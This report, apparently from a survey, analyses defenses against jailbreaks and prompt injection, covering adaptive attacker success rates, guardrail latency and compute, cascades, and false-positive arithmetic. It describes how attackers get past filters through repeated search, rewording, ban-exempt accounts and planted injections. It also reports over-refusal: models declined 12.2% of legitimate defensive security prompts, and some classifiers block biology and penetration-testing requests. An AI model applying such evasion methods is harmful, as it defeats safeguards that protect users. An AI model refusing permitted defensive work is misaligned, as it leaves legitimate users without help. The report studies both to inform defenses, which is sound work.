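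In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested newer models that had no added defense. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, most of them about prompt injection or leaked secrets. In one, the attacker tried to get a forged review score accepted. The attacker could make up to 15 attempts and saw the response to each, while the defender started fresh every time.

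| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These models would have looked almost perfectly safe in a benchmark that stopped after one attempt. Extra attempts alone don't seem to explain the difference. In a separate small test on three scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 cases when they could see their earlier attempts and in none of 36 when they could not.

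The gap in success rates between one attempt and 15 comes partly from the study's design, because Jain, Hartmann and Li revised their scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The rates were still rising at the fifteenth attempt, so the limit of 15 also kept them lower. They are far below the rates that Nasr and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that models have become safer, because the search attacker in that earlier study had up to 800 attempts and the tasks were different.

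Jain, Hartmann and Li also reduced attack success across six scenarios from 41% to 26% by adding one paragraph to the prompt. The paragraph told the model to trust the main task description over later additions that contradict it. It stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but had no effect in a scenario about protecting a password. A prompt can therefore help against an attacker who adapts, if it addresses the weakness the attacker is using.

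### Weak adaptive tests

Tests labeled "adaptive" still vary widely in quality. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a new jailbreak defense, describes two adaptive attacks. One adds standard injection phrases to existing jailbreaks. The other replaces words with synonyms to evade the defense's search for similar prompts in a database of known jailbreaks. The synonyms made this search miss more attacks, but the defense as a whole detected more attacks than it did with the original wording.

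This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a capable attacker would notice that the new wording did worse and go back to the old one. The test mainly shows that one way of rewriting prompts doesn't work. It also targeted one component, although Tramèr and colleagues had advised in 2020 that attackers should target the full defense where possible.

*Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) uses a much harder test. It attacks JBShield, an existing jailbreak detector, and then proposes a replacement. For both detectors, the attacker knows how the detector works, including its thresholds, and can use that knowledge to redesign the attack. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is unsafe and the detector misses it. This test is close to what the earlier research on images recommended.

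### How strong a test attacker should be

Even before chatbots were common, practitioners doubted that real attackers resembled the ones in research. *Ares* (2022), a paper about testing image classifiers, argued that most research used a threat model that gave practitioners no reason to care. It cited a survey in which organizations had heard of such attacks but considered them "futuristic". Researchers and practitioners now have the same dispute about language models, over three advantages that researchers give their attackers.

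The search attacker received confidence scores from the filters, while someone attacking a real product usually sees only an answer or a refusal, and so has less to learn from. The contest partly answers this objection, because people succeeded without scores and without being told about the defenses. However, they could still watch the agent's reasoning, which a product may hide.

Keeping the defense secret probably helps less than its designers hope. MELON depends on a hidden second run of the task. On Llama 3.3, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with exact details of how it worked.

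Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, as is customary in computer security. Encryption depends on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't offer that kind of security.

That standard makes sense where one success could be catastrophic, or where the first person to succeed can pass the method on. It is less useful for a company worried about spam. If a filter cuts the number of spam messages the company's model writes by 90%, the company benefits even though a skilled attacker can still get past the filter.

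A test attacker can fail hundreds of times without losing an account. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports using an automated attack to get past jailbreak classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. The accounts used against OpenAI's classifier were exempt from bans. The institute says a standard account would probably be banned after so many flagged attempts, so it recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

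Suppose a company suspends any account after ten blocked attempts. With Model Armor on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 22 tries. If the filter had blocked every failed try, the company would have suspended the account before the attack worked in at least half of the successful searches. In practice, some attempts get past the filter but fail to jailbreak the model, so they don't count toward the ten. The attacker can also open new accounts and continue with what has worked so far. Suspensions would make the attack slower and more expensive, but it could still succeed.

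Account monitoring should work better against jailbreaks than against prompt injections, because a jailbreaker makes every attempt as a user of the product. Someone planning a prompt injection can practice privately, then plant the finished text where a victim's agent will read it, so the victim's account may show only one attempt. But the attacker needs a realistic target to practice on. When Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the same model but in only 12% on a different model.

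In another test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when the defending model saw each attempt separately and 31.5% of the time when it could see earlier attempts in the same conversation. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gandalf the Red* that evaluations often overlook both how attackers adapt and how defenses burden legitimate users. They recommend combining several defenses, limiting what an application can be used for, and using defenses that respond to a user's earlier behavior, such as by temporarily blocking them.

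Both sides agree that a breakable filter can stop casual misuse. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but useful, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Cisco Talos found that most attackers in its logs used simple methods, so blocking those methods could be a large benefit. That benefit still needs testing for each product, because Prompt Guard caught every shared jailbreak prompt in Wang and colleagues' benchmark but had little effect on AgentDojo's well-known injection template on Gemini.

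In a 2026 version of their paper, retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see hardly any improvement against the best attacks. They also worry that the layers of hidden defenses that protect users keep outsiders from testing the system properly.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one test for two purposes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes protecting a system against a real attacker, where the details of the application matter, from using attacks to measure progress in machine learning. Testing against an unlimited attacker suits the second purpose. A company choosing a filter also needs to know how many attempts an ordinary user would need to get past it, how many of those attempts would raise a flag, and how much skill they would take. Davies comes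 closer to this by measuring how many hours his team needs to find a universal jailbreak.

### Breakable defenses in products

The AgentDojo results don't show that defenses in products hold up better against adaptive attackers than the rest. They should hold up better if companies turned the others down because such attackers could break them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attacker succeeded 90% of the time against Model Armor, which Google sells, and 94% of the time against Prompt Guard, which Meta distributes for others to run. It succeeded 89% of the time against MELON, which had no adopters in Wang, Li and Tian's count of agent defenses, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

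The same pattern appears with jailbreaks, although there is less evidence. Adaptive attackers broke RPO and Circuit Breakers, as well as the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. Those companies know their defenses can fail. Nasr and Carlini, who led the attack on the 12 defenses, work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of their coauthors work at Google DeepMind.

Whether a defense can be broken therefore doesn't by itself distinguish the defenses that companies use from the ones they don't. The two groups might still differ in how much work they add for the attacker, but most of these studies weren't designed to measure that under real product conditions. They might also differ in how much they interfere with ordinary use. Prompt Guard left the agent almost as useful as before, while PIGuard nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. But Model Armor and MELON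 reduced the agent's usefulness by about the same amount, and only Model Armor is a product.

RPO and Circuit Breakers were public in 2024, but Nasr and colleagues didn't publish their attacks until October 2025. A company that passed over either defense in 2024 can't have been reacting to those results, though it may have run similar tests privately.

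## Latency and computing cost

A company can estimate what a defense costs to run before anyone attacks it, so companies could have turned down expensive defenses in 2023 or 2024 without waiting for adaptive tests. Cost is a convincing reason to reject SmoothLLM and the more general forms of erase-and-check, but it explains much less about why companies did not adopt defenses that need no extra model calls.

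### What a latency budget covers

A latency budget is the most delay that a company will accept from one part of its product. Engineers track several quantities:

- The time to the first word is how long the user looks at a blank screen.
- The time per word after that determines whether the text keeps up with the reader.
- The slowest-case delay is usually the 95th percentile, or P95, which 95% of requests stay within. An average can look fine while one user in twenty waits far too long.
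- Throughput is how much text the company's chips can process per second for all users together. A defense that uses up throughput makes requests queue, or forces the company to buy more chips.

*ADTGuard* (2026) shows how delays before the first token and delays on later tokens add up when a safeguard runs while the model is writing. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 512-token answer, the unprotected model took 104 milliseconds (ms) to produce the first token and 18.7 ms for each later one, or 9.6 seconds in total. The safeguard raised these times to 127 ms, 21.0 ms and 10.8 seconds. Few users would notice the extra delay before the first token. Most of the 12% increase in total time comes from the 2.3 ms added to every later token.

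Percentage increases in latency can mislead when the baseline is small. With a 128-token prompt, the same safeguard nearly doubled the time to the first token, but only from 25 ms to 46 ms.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production guardrail that runs on every request and response, with a time limit set as a fixed fraction of the application's processing time. This works out to under 100 ms for 90% of guardrail calls. The guardrail meets the limit by outputting a single token, "allow" or "block", so nearly all its time goes to processing the input. It also caches its processing of the long instructions that begin every check. The measurements exclude network and application delays, so a user would wait somewhat longer.

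The guardrail processes at most 4,096 tokens. About 2.1% of production traffic is longer, and the system rejects it without using any computing time. A company with such a limit must either block long prompts, which turns away harmless users, or let them through unchecked, which lets attackers avoid the guardrail by writing longer prompts.

### Checking an answer before the user sees it

In the *ADTGuard* example, a user who could otherwise start reading after a tenth of a second would wait almost ten seconds for a check that needs the whole answer. Checking the answer in chunks, as Azure OpenAI does by default, shortens the wait.

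*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for three ways to do this. An answer has *N* tokens in *M* chunks of about a sentence each, the model writes *v* tokens per second, and each check takes *D* seconds. The total times are:

one check at the end = N/v + D

pause for a check after every chunk = N/v + M·D

check each chunk while the model writes the next = N/v + (M − 1)·Δ + D

Here Δ = max(0, D − N/(M·v)) is how far the guardrail falls behind on each chunk. If checking a chunk takes less time than writing it, Δ is zero.

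In the paper's tests, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 ms. The table applies the formulas to two assumed writing speeds and excludes the time the model takes to read the prompt.

| Method | First words, 50 tokens per second | Finished | First words, 500 tokens per second | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
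| Pause after every chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.06 s | 0.90 s |
| Check while writing | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.06 s | 0.60 s |

At the slower speed, an answer checked as it is written finishes at about the same time as one checked only at the end, and its first words appear three seconds sooner. At the faster speed, the model writes faster than the guardrail can check. Text reaches the user at the pace of whichever is slower, so *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures a guardrail's delay relative to the model's time per token. A guardrail that was fast enough for last year's model may delay the output of a faster successor.

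Checking an answer in pieces means the company makes 16 calls instead of one, and the guardrail has to judge the beginning of the answer without the rest of it. SmoothLLM in its original form can't use this method because its vote requires all the answers to be complete.

### What each design costs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's newer classifiers, compare a probe with a small guardrail by counting arithmetic operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per token for each of its weights, so a classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. A linear probe needs two operations for each number it reads. For a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, they calculate:

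2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers per layer ≈ 377,000 operations per token

By this estimate, the probe needs about 21,000 times less computation than the classifier. But the estimate seems to use dimensions that are too small for Gemma 3 27B, which appears to have 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each. The larger dimensions would give about 667,000 operations and a ratio of about 12,000. Either way, the probe's computation is negligible next to the 54 billion operations the main model needs for each token.

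The same rule gives a rough comparison of the other designs. Suppose a model with 27 billion weights reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 512-token answer. Suppose also that any guardrail or filter has 4 billion weights.

| Defense | Extra computation | What has to finish before the first words appear |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM with 10 copies | 900%, plus the judge | All ten answers and the vote |
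| Erase-and-check, up to 20 tokens from the end | About 200% | Up to 21 checks of the prompt |
| Guardrail that reads everything once | About 15% | The check of the prompt or of the first chunk |
| Linear probe on all layers | About 0.001% | Almost nothing |

These are estimates of computation, which can differ a lot from delay. A company with spare chips could run SmoothLLM's ten copies in parallel, so the user would wait only for the slowest copy and the vote. The company would still need about ten times as many chips to serve the same number of users.

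The proportion of computation a guardrail adds depends on the size of the model it protects. The same 4-billion-weight classifier would add about 50% to a model with 8 billion weights and about 1% to one with 400 billion. Academic researchers often test guardrails on small models because they are cheap to run, which makes the added computation look proportionally larger than it would be for a large developer.

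If the attacker can scatter up to *d* tokens through a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of texts that erase-and-check may have to check is:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

A defense that checks a prompt and every version of it with up to six tokens erased needs about 768,000 checks for a 30-token prompt and about 56 million for a 60-token prompt. At 36 ms each, the checks for the shorter prompt would take more than seven hours if run one after another. Erasing up to 20 tokens only from the end would take about three quarters of a second for either prompt. A filter that reads from left to right could cut this time further by reusing its work on the part the versions share.

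Defenses that add text to the prompt cause little delay. *ADTGuard* measured a delay of about 0.1 ms for each additional prompt token on the unprotected model, so a defensive string of 20 tokens would add about 2 ms. Deliberative alignment causes a much longer delay because the model has to generate reasoning about safety rules. At 18.7 ms per generated token, 200 tokens of this reasoning would take 3.7 seconds.

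### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade saves money because most traffic never reaches the expensive check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea back to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, in which a cheap first layer quickly discarded most of the image. If the first check costs C₁, the second costs C₂, and the first sends on a share *p* of the traffic, the expected cost per request is:

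expected cost = C₁ + p · C₂

Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade whose first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier's cost, C₂, is set to 1, the cascade's expected cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%. Halving its computation would therefore save 38% of the total, compared with 12% from halving the share of escalated traffic. This makes a probe attractive as a first stage, because it needs almost no computation. In Anthropic's later system, a probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the expected computation to about 0.055, or one eighteenth of running the second classifier on everything. In the example with the 27-billion-weight model, extra computation would fall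 from about 15% to 0.8%.

The formula gives the average delay, but the slowest requests can take longer than they would with the slow check alone. Suppose the fast check takes 12 ms, the slow one takes 36 ms, and escalated requests go through both in turn. With 10% escalation, the average delay is 15.6 ms, but the P95 is 48 ms, compared with 36 ms for the slow check alone. Users whose harmless questions often look suspicious, such as biologists, would regularly get the longer delay.

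A cascade also can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from their own red-teaming. They could tolerate the false alarms because the second classifier would review them, but each review uses more compute. A company that wants to use less compute has to raise the threshold, and then some attacks will never reach the better classifier.

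### Measured delays

In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues measured how much each guardrail added to the average response time. They tested ordinary prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous, using high-end Nvidia H800 chips. Most guardrails added no more than about half a second, and the perplexity filter, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard added a negligible amount. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, and GradientCuff, which examines how small changes to the prompt affect the model's refusal, were the slowest.

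SmoothLLM was not among the slowest defenses, although it generates several answers to each prompt. It added less delay than the version of WildGuard that checks answers. One likely reason is that an idle chip can process several copies of a prompt together. A busy product doesn't have that spare capacity, so a defense that adds little delay in a laboratory can still greatly reduce throughput in production.

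SelfDefend hides delay from the user by sending the prompt to a second model at the same time as the main one. Wang and colleagues found that the delay was negligible, but the company still pays for both models.

The same guardrail model took longer to check answers than to check prompts. An input check can shorten the average response time when the traffic contains attacks, because a blocked prompt never reaches the main model. This saving would be small in a product where attacks are rare.

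*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on simulated household tasks in which GPT-4o planned a robot's actions. It measured the time each guardrail itself used during a safe task.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Guardrail time per safe task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | One call to a specially trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 s |
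| RoboGuard | A language model adapts formal safety rules to the scene | 7.59 s |
| MADRA | Several language models debate the instruction | 9.72 s |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every action | 22.81 s |

The differences come mostly from how often a guardrail calls a language model and how much that model writes. Like AgentSpec, RoboSafe and RoboGuard enforce rules, but they use a language model to apply them. RoboSafe had the lowest attack success rate in the study, so its extra time did improve protection, but it also stopped most safe tasks.

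### Defenses that look fast because they fail

Timing a defense during attacks can make a weak defense look fast. Liu, Wu and Sakuma (2026) point out in *Capability-Routed Guard* that an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so attacking a weak defense takes less time.

Suppose a test gives an attacker up to ten attempts, and the model takes 20 seconds to answer each. A weak defense adds two seconds per attempt and fails on the second attempt, so the test ends after 44 seconds. A strong defense adds one second per attempt and withstands all ten, which takes 210 seconds. A table of total times would make the weak defense look almost five times faster, although it adds twice as much delay to each request.

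Liu and colleagues avoid this by timing defenses only when they were active and stopped the attack. By that measure, their guardrail takes about as long as two competitors and much less time than two others. It uses a smaller model to work out what the user is really asking for, decides whether to block the request or limit the main model's reasoning, and audits the answer afterwards.

This measure is fairer to strong defenses, but it still doesn't reflect the delay ordinary users would experience. The guardrail saves time on many attacks by blocking them before the main model runs. But a harmless request usually goes through the first analysis, the main model and the final audit, which can't begin until there is an answer. For a company, the delay on harmless requests matters most, because they make up nearly all of its traffic.

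Early stopping also distorts tests on harmless tasks. In the robot study, the fastest version of EMBGuard appeared to make the robot 4% faster than with no guardrail, because the average included wrongly blocked tasks, which end early. The table above avoids this problem because it includes only the guardrail's own time.

### When cost rules out a defense

Small classifiers are now cheap enough that price alone rarely rules them out. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service that answers narrow questions, such as how to classify an input, up to ten times faster than the same model does through OpenAI's standard service. According to the news report *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the service costs $0.10 per million input tokens, and output is free. At that price, checking a million exchanges of 1,512 tokens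 each would cost about $150.

The speed figures in that report come from OpenAI's customers. Sierra reports a 95th-percentile (P95) latency below 280 ms. Datadog, which uses the service to score the risk of commands before an agent runs them, reports that its P95 is 40 times faster than with other frontier models. Neither figure comes from a test against jailbreaks. Sierra's 280 ms limit is well above the 100 ms in *Persona Guardrail*, although the two may not include the same network delays.

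Falling computing prices help a guardrail more than they help SmoothLLM. They make each answer from the main model cheaper, but SmoothLLM's ten answers still cost ten times as much as one. A company that can afford the extra computation could instead use a larger model or let its existing one reason for longer, and its customers would probably prefer either.

Delay matters less when the model reasons for many seconds before it answers. A half-second input check can run during that time without delaying the first word. The same half second would be a serious problem in a voice product. The language-learning company Speak, for example, says the Decisions API cut its app's time to the next action from 1.4 seconds to 0.13.

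NVIDIA (2026) estimates that checking every message, model response and tool call in an agent's session could require tens or even hundreds of decisions. The estimate is plausible, though NVIDIA uses it to promote a chip system that it says makes such decisions up to 20 times faster than the hardware that security companies commonly use. If the agent waited for every check, a hundred checks would add 28 seconds at 280 ms each, or 3.6 seconds at 36 ms each. Even 28 seconds is less than 1% of an hour-long programming session.

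Even a moderate percentage overhead can be too much for a developer with very heavy traffic. Cunningham and colleagues write that an earlier Anthropic system's 23% overhead, together with its refusal rate, limited how widely the company could deploy it. A bank with a few thousand chatbot conversations a day might readily accept 23%, but it usually can't install a probe, the kind of check that adds the least computation.

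In products where users expect an immediate answer, added latency and computation are strong reasons not to use SmoothLLM, erase-and-check for scattered tokens, or guardrails that reason at length. These burdens can't explain why a company would leave out a self-reminder or RPO, which add a few milliseconds. With circuit breakers, the extra work is in training and retesting each new model, which latency measurements don't include.

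## False positives and the rarity of attacks

A filter that is fast and cheap to run can still be unusable if it blocks too many harmless requests. Attacks are probably a tiny share of traffic in most products, so a filter that looks accurate in a paper may block a thousand ordinary requests for every attack it catches. That rate is too high for a shopping assistant, but a developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might reasonably accept it.

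### How many blocked requests are attacks

The answer depends on the base rate *b* (the share of traffic that is an attack), the detection rate *d* (the share of attacks the filter blocks) and the false positive rate *f*. As shares of all traffic, the filter correctly blocks *b·d* and wrongly blocks (1 − *b*)·*f*. Together these make up the flag rate, so:

share of blocks that are attacks = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

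Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is an attack, or 100 a day. A filter that detects 95% of attacks catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also blocks about 100,000 harmless requests, so about one in 1,050 blocked requests is an attack. If the rate is 0.05%, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, and about one in 54 blocked requests is an attack. The perplexity filter, which flagged about one ordinary instruction in ten in its original tests, would wrongly block about a million requests a day.

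Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of blocked requests that are attacks. If the filter with the 0.05% false positive rate caught all 100 attacks, that share would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 3.7%. Half of all blocked requests would be attacks only if the filter wrongly blocked about one harmless request in 105,000.

The assumed base rate matters just as much:

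| Base rate | Attacks per day | Share of blocks that are attacks, 1% false positives | Share of blocks that are attacks, 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 49% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8.7% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.09% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.009% | 0.2% |

Outsiders rarely know what share of a product's requests are attacks, but they can estimate an upper limit from the share that a classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's newer classifiers, which look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged 0.05% of live traffic during a month-long shadow deployment. If every flag was correct and the classifiers caught 95% of attacks, about one request in 1,900 was an attack of this kind. If any flags were wrong, the share was lower.

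### When a block is worth its cost

A company can derive a blocking threshold from two costs. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request and *M* the cost of missing an attack. If a request has probability *p* of being an attack, blocking it costs (1 − *p*)·*W* on average, and allowing it costs *p·M*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

p > W / (W + M)

For a shopping assistant, blocking a legitimate request might cost $1 in lost sales, and missing a jailbreak might cost $10 in staff time. The shop should then block a request only if the chance that it is an attack is at least 1 in 11, or about 9%. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, suppose that one missed attack in 10,000 leads to $10 billion of damage. The average missed attack then costs $1 million, and if blocking a legitimate request still costs $1, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

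The same costs show whether a whole filter is worth running. This table uses the product with 10 million requests and 100 attacks a day:

| | Filter with 1% false positives | Filter with 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cost of wrong blocks | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Daily savings for the shop | $950 | $950 |
| Daily savings for the biology model | $95 million | $95 million |

The shop loses money with either filter, and the biology developer gains from both. A shop may therefore be right to leave out a published guardrail, even if the guardrail works exactly as its paper reports. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the 0.05% filter would save the shop $95,000 a day and cost it $5,000. The dollar figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the damage from a biological attack well, but the two thresholds are so far apart that even large errors would not make them equal.

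Guardrails don't usually report *p*. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) describes the usual alternative, a risk score with a fixed limit for blocking. If engineers trained the guardrail on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a score of 0.95 may mean odds of 19 to 1 that a prompt from that mixture is an attack. In traffic with one attack per 100,000 requests, the same score means a chance of about one in 5,300. That chance is far below the shop's threshold but far above the biology developer's.

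Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail company Enkrypt AI, argue that catching more harmful content always reduces usefulness, raises false positives or adds delay. That is a good description of changing the threshold on one classifier. It is less convincing when a company builds a better classifier, which can reduce both missed harmful content and false positives.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, and it expected many false positives. Anthropic calls the likely harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

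When the classifier blocks a biology question to Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answers it instead. A wrong block therefore does less harm, which makes it easier to justify blocking more. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in its tests. If the new version catches the same dangerous requests, roughly 85% of the earlier blocks were of questions that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer.

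Letting users see a filter can also increase its false positives. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, but later decided to make them visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be targeted more narrowly.

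### Why tests and live traffic give different rates

Published false positive rates and live flag rates differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because they come from different kinds of text.

| Source of the requests | Filter | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, 1,000 prompts | SelfDefend, the highest of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested | 22.1% |
| AlpacaEval, 805 ordinary instructions | GradientCuff, the highest in the same study | 8.3% |
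| 1,000 harmless prompts written by a chatbot | OpenAI's moderation filter | 2.2% |
| The same 1,000 prompts | *GuardrailAgent* | 1.6% |
| The same 1,000 prompts | Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% |
| WildChat, a public chat log | Anthropic's classifiers | 0.1%, set in advance |
| Live traffic to Claude | Anthropic's classifiers | 0.036% to 0.073% |

XSTest and OR-Bench test for over-refusal using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest is a small, hand-written set with questions such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues drew their 1,000 prompts from the 80,000 in OR-Bench. These tests are useful for comparing how filters handle difficult cases, but the false positive rates they produce don't belong in the base-rate formula, because most of what people ask a chatbot doesn't sound dangerous.

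For example, suppose a filter wrongly blocks 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and 0.01% of all other harmless requests. It would score 20% on an over-refusal test. If only 0.2% of a product's harmless traffic sounds dangerous, the rate there is:

0.002 × 20% + 0.998 × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%

Both results are correct, and a company that relied on the test alone would expect 400 times too many wrong blocks.

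*GuardrailAgent* used ChatGPT to generate legal, harmless prompts, such as an email asking a professor for more time on homework. These prompts contain few of the ambiguous requests that real users make. Some of GuardrailAgent's errors came from its database of known jailbreaks. It blocked a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome because the database contained a similar, apparently innocent travel prompt.

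A thousand prompts are also too few to measure the rates that matter in a large product. Llama Guard 4's 0.1% comes from a single blocked prompt, so its true rate on such prompts could plausibly be from almost zero to about 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.05%, researchers would need to test about 6,000 harmless prompts and see none blocked.

WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real people and ChatGPT, is closer to ordinary use. Users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. Some were trying to get forbidden content, so the share of conversations that a filter flags includes correct detections as well as false positives. People who accept such an offer may also differ from a company's customers.

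Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds on WildChat, tuning two systems to flag 0.1% of it and the second stage of a third to do the same on its own. On live traffic, the three systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. The WildChat rate was therefore the right order of magnitude but did not predict the twofold difference between systems. The live rates are low partly because these classifiers cover only certain weapons, while many published guardrails cover everything from hate speech to fraud.

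Live traffic gives the most relevant flag rate, but nobody has labeled which requests were harmless. Even an investigation may not show whether a flagged request was harmless. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who evaded geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut off their access without knowing whether they were trying to make a dangerous pathogen.

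The rate at which a safeguard triggers also depends on whether it is counted per session or per request. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If a session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. Both figures include correct blocks, so neither is a false positive rate.

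### Several filters at once

Many products run several filters and block a request if any of them objects. If *n* filters each have a false positive rate *f* and make independent errors, then:

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Five filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests would together block 4.9% of them if their mistakes were independent, or about 490,000 a day in the example. If all five made the same mistakes, the combined rate would stay at 1%.

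Overlap has the opposite effect on detection, because filters that miss the same attacks add no protection. The table shows two filters that each have 1% false positives and detect 80% of attacks:

| When the product blocks | How the filters' verdicts relate | False positives | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| If either filter flags the request | Independent | 1.99% | 96% |
| Only if both flag it | Independent | 0.01% | 64% |
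| Under either rule | Identical | 1% | 80% |

In practice, two filters' errors are partly correlated. A good second filter wrongly flags the same harmless requests as the first but misses different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, an activation probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. When every combination was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a probe and a classifier together also stopped more attacks than two classifiers.

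A cascade avoids this build-up because its first stage cannot block a request by itself. In Anthropic's system, the second stage cleared about 99% of the requests that the first-stage probe escalated.

False positives also add up when an agent goes through many checks in one task. If each of 100 checks has a false positive rate of 0.1% and the errors are independent, the checks would interrupt 9.5% of harmless tasks. In practice, the errors probably cluster, so that most tasks would finish without a block but a task such as repairing a security tool might trigger several.

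The clustering of false positives among certain users also makes automatic bans risky. Suppose a company suspends any account with three flags in a day, and each user sends 20 requests a day. An ordinary user with a false positive rate of 0.05% per request would almost never reach three flags. A biologist whose questions all sound dangerous might have a rate of 20%, and would then reach three flags on 79% of days.

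### Who gets blocked

In the example of the filter with a 0.05% rate, 80% of the requests it wrongly blocks are among the 0.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A filter can therefore have a low average rate and still cause a serious problem for a small group. Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar tendency in their own work, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

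*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help people who defend computer systems. It analyzed 2,390 prompts from a contest in which student teams protected live systems against professional attackers. All the prompts served a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes evasive and overly general answers. The models refused none of the requests about log analysis, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack.

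Explaining the purpose of a request seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization or the contest, compared with 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same prompts fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, because attackers make them too.

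The study tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and measured their own refusals without separate filters, so its percentages don't describe current products. Anthropic now lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering among the uses that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should allow. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, still warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models.

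Some classifiers block legitimate professionals by design. Anthropic puts penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, in a "high-risk dual use" category that Fable 5 is supposed to block. The classifier is therefore working as intended when it stops an authorized tester's harmless request. A company that counts only unintended blocks will report fewer false positives than its users experience.

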